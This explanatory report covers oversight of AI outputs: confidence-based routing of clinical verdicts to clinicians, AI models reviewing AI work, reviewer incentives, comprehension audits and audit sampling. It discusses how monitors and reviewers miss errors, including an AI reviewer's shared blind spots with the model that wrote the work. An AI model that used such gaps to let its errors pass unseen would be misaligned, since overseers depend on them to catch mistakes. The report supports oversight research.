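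In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) looked at what errors such rules might catch. They had small AI models that run on a local computer read 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis and fill in 185 fields for each. The best model was right in 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields, but only 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of fields that required choosing a category. Most date and number errors were mechanical, such as a wrong format or a three-part measurement in a single field, and a rule could detect them. In text and category fields, the model misread negations or chose the wrong term, but the result still looked well formed.

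Li and colleagues conclude that software should check the mechanical fields and people should concentrate on those that need interpretation. This is sensible, but the benefit looks small in their data. Only eight of the 185 fields were dates or numbers, and at the accuracy reported for those eight, they would contain about half an error per report. At the model's overall accuracy of 86%, about 26 fields per report would be wrong, so rules that caught every date and number error would remove about 2% of all errors. Rules could also catch some errors in other fields, such as a term that is not on the permitted list, but Li and colleagues do not count the errors their rules caught.

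Rules might be more useful for checking people's work. A research assistant who filled in the same fields by hand got 98.4% of them right, which left about three wrong per report. Most of those errors were mechanical too, such as reading a measurement correctly but failing to split it across three fields.

Error rates also varied widely between reports. The best model got more than a third of the fields wrong in a few reports, and a reviewer used to occasional errors could easily underestimate how many fields were wrong in one of these. A simple rule sending unusually formatted reports for full review might prevent this, since odd formatting was one cause of the worst results.

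### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A manager who wants a certain level of reliability needs to know how much human review it will take. Chatrath and colleagues developed READY to estimate this. They tested it on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was, and verdicts below a chosen level of confidence went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

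reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a confidence level for each of 16 AI systems, and the other half to test it. A system passed if they could show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because its stated confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and it could pass only if people reviewed every case. A buyer who compared only accuracy scores would not see these differences in staffing cost.

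The amount of review rises steeply with the target. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

These figures depend on the assumption that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure that rate, but they calculated the lowest rate at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians instead left every correct verdict alone and fixed 40% of the wrong ones, like the invented clinic reviewer, they would resolve roughly 67% of Sonnet 5's doubtful cases and 79% of GPT-5.4's, so both systems would narrowly fail.

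Reviewers cannot correct the AI's confident errors because they never see those cases. With Sonnet 5, people did not see 70.4% of cases, and the model's verdict was wrong in about 16% of those. These errors make up about 11% of all cases, far too many for most medical work. The cases that clinicians do review are mostly hard. Errors are common among them, which should help reviewers stay attentive, but each error takes more thought to recognise.

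### An AI system as the second reviewer

AI reviewers do not get bored, and an organisation can run one on every output. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how many errors such a reviewer would catch. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted one error of each of five types in every piece, then had the same model review the pieces in a new session, without the conversation that produced them.

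The table shows the share of errors it caught. The last two columns apply those rates to the clinic reviewer, assuming the reviewer misses 60% of every type of error. One column treats the two checks as unrelated, and the other uses the formula for high dependence.

| Type of error | Caught by the AI | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, at high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 31% | 46% |
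| Contradiction | 37% | 38% | 49% |
| Wording that readers could misunderstand | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Omission | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Unsuitable for the intended setting | 13% | 52% | 56% |

An AI reviewer like this one could nearly halve the number of wrong facts that get through if its failures were unrelated to the human reviewer's. It would add little protection against omissions, which people also find hard to spot. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 found 60% of planted mistakes in the study of published AI papers, although the two tests used different material.

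A model may also share blind spots with the system it checks. Song cites research by Tsui on 14 openly available models, which failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared to come from someone else. Song expected review in a new session to solve this problem, but it caught 27.1% of errors, which is not clearly different from the 28.3% caught by review in the original session. Asking for another review in the original session did worse, at 22.7%. These comparisons are rough because Song left out one of the three runs of same-session review, whose records could not be verified. A different company's model might share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the output, but Song did not test one.

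AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which take time to check. Song's AI reviewer made about 4.5 comments on each piece, and only 1.4 of them matched a planted error, though some of the others may have pointed out real faults. False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 clinic drafts contain errors, and an AI reviewer catches 48% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the good drafts. It would flag 24 wrong drafts and 199 good ones. About nine in ten flags would be mistaken, and the human reviewer could soon start dismissing flags out of habit.

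An AI reviewer may be most useful for reading what the human reviewer has no time to read. Wang and colleagues traced errors through failed runs by AI agents and judged that an independent reviewer with access to the full record could have caught most of the errors. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again. An AI model made these judgements after the runs had failed, and nobody has yet tested such a reviewer on these runs.

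### Paying for vigilance

Reviewers may check less because careful checking is not worth their effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model of the human-AI contracting paradox, in which supervision costs more as the AI improves. The model is by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the business school.

The reasoning is simple if the employer pays for each correct output. Careful checking earns the reviewer more only when the AI is wrong and the extra care reveals it. The reviewer will therefore check carefully only if

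pay per correct output ≥ cost of careful checking ÷ (error rate × increase in the chance of catching an error)

Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer 20 cents' worth of effort per draft and raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 90%. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong, the pay must be at least $4 per correct draft to make careful checking worthwhile. If 0.5% are wrong, it must be at least $80. At $80, an employer might reasonably accept the AI's errors or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton lists both as possible responses.

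Yin and colleagues proved more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. More elaborate schemes of this kind, such as bonuses for a perfect month, might slow the growth but cannot stop it.

The paradox depends on paying for correct outputs, nearly all of which would be correct without checking. An employer could instead pay only for confirmed corrections. In the example, the bonus would still have to be $80, but the reviewer would earn it on only 0.45% of drafts, so the average cost would be 36 cents per draft. Someone would have to confirm each correction, and reviewers who dislike uncertain income would want a larger bonus.

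Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for catching seeded errors. This solves both problems because the employer already knows the right answer and can choose how often the bonus is available. If 2% of drafts contain a seeded error, a bonus of $20 is enough, and the average cost is again 36 cents per draft, or $108 a day for 300 drafts. Careful checking would catch about 0.75 more real errors a day, so each additional error caught would cost about $144. That would be worthwhile for errors such as wrong doses, but not for wrong opening times.

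In these models, reviewers know the error rate and choose how much effort to make. That fits the people in the coding study who knowingly accepted work without examining it. It fits Toft's involuntary automaticity much less well, because a bonus will not make reviewers start checking if they believe they already are. Incentives other than money also matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also identifies existing incentives as a reason people rely too heavily on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop targets for the number of outputs reviewed, and that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

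### Keeping the knowledge needed to check

Alertness and bonuses will not help a reviewer who no longer understands the work. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who used AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

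Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do some of their work without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge its output. They also recommend rotating people between tasks and enforcing breaks. Enforcing breaks fits Mackworth's finding that detection fell after the first half-hour. But they drew these proposals from earlier research and did not test whether the combination reduces missed errors in AI outputs.

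Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter measure for companies that develop advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research that AI helped produce and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. At least one of them must understand each important part. The auditors expect them to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and to know the results well, but not to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field already knows.

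If the team fails an audit, it would have to stop work that depends on the research until it has corrected the problem. Repeated failures would suspend its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to prepare better if they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

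Comprehension audits are also untested. They address a lack of understanding, which is more often the biologist's difficulty than the inattention that seeded errors address. However, a team could explain an analysis fluently and still have missed a mistake in it. A trial could assign only some teams to face audits, then compare how many planted errors each group finds. Each audit would take several experts' time, so the method suits a few important projects rather than hundreds of drafts a day.

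### How many outputs to sample

An organisation that cannot afford a second check of everything can check a random sample. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − error rate × share of errors the auditor catches)ⁿ

where n is the number of outputs in the sample. The table assumes that 0.5% of outputs are wrong.

| Auditor | Chance of finding an error in 200 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
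|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 63% | 598 |
| Misses 60% of errors | 33% | 1,497 |

A manager who samples 200 outputs and hears of no errors has therefore learned very little, especially if the auditor is no better than the clinic reviewer. Reviewing the larger samples at five minutes per output would take about 50 and 125 hours.

If a perfect auditor finds no errors in 598 outputs, a manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. If the auditor misses 60% of errors, the same result shows only that the rate is below about 1.25%. The manager therefore also needs to measure the auditor's miss rate, which could be done by planting known errors in the sample.

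Sampling works less well when errors cluster. If a software update makes the AI give wrong doses for one afternoon, no sample from other days, however large, will contain those errors. Spreading the sample over every day and every type of draft reduces this risk without adding to the auditor's work.
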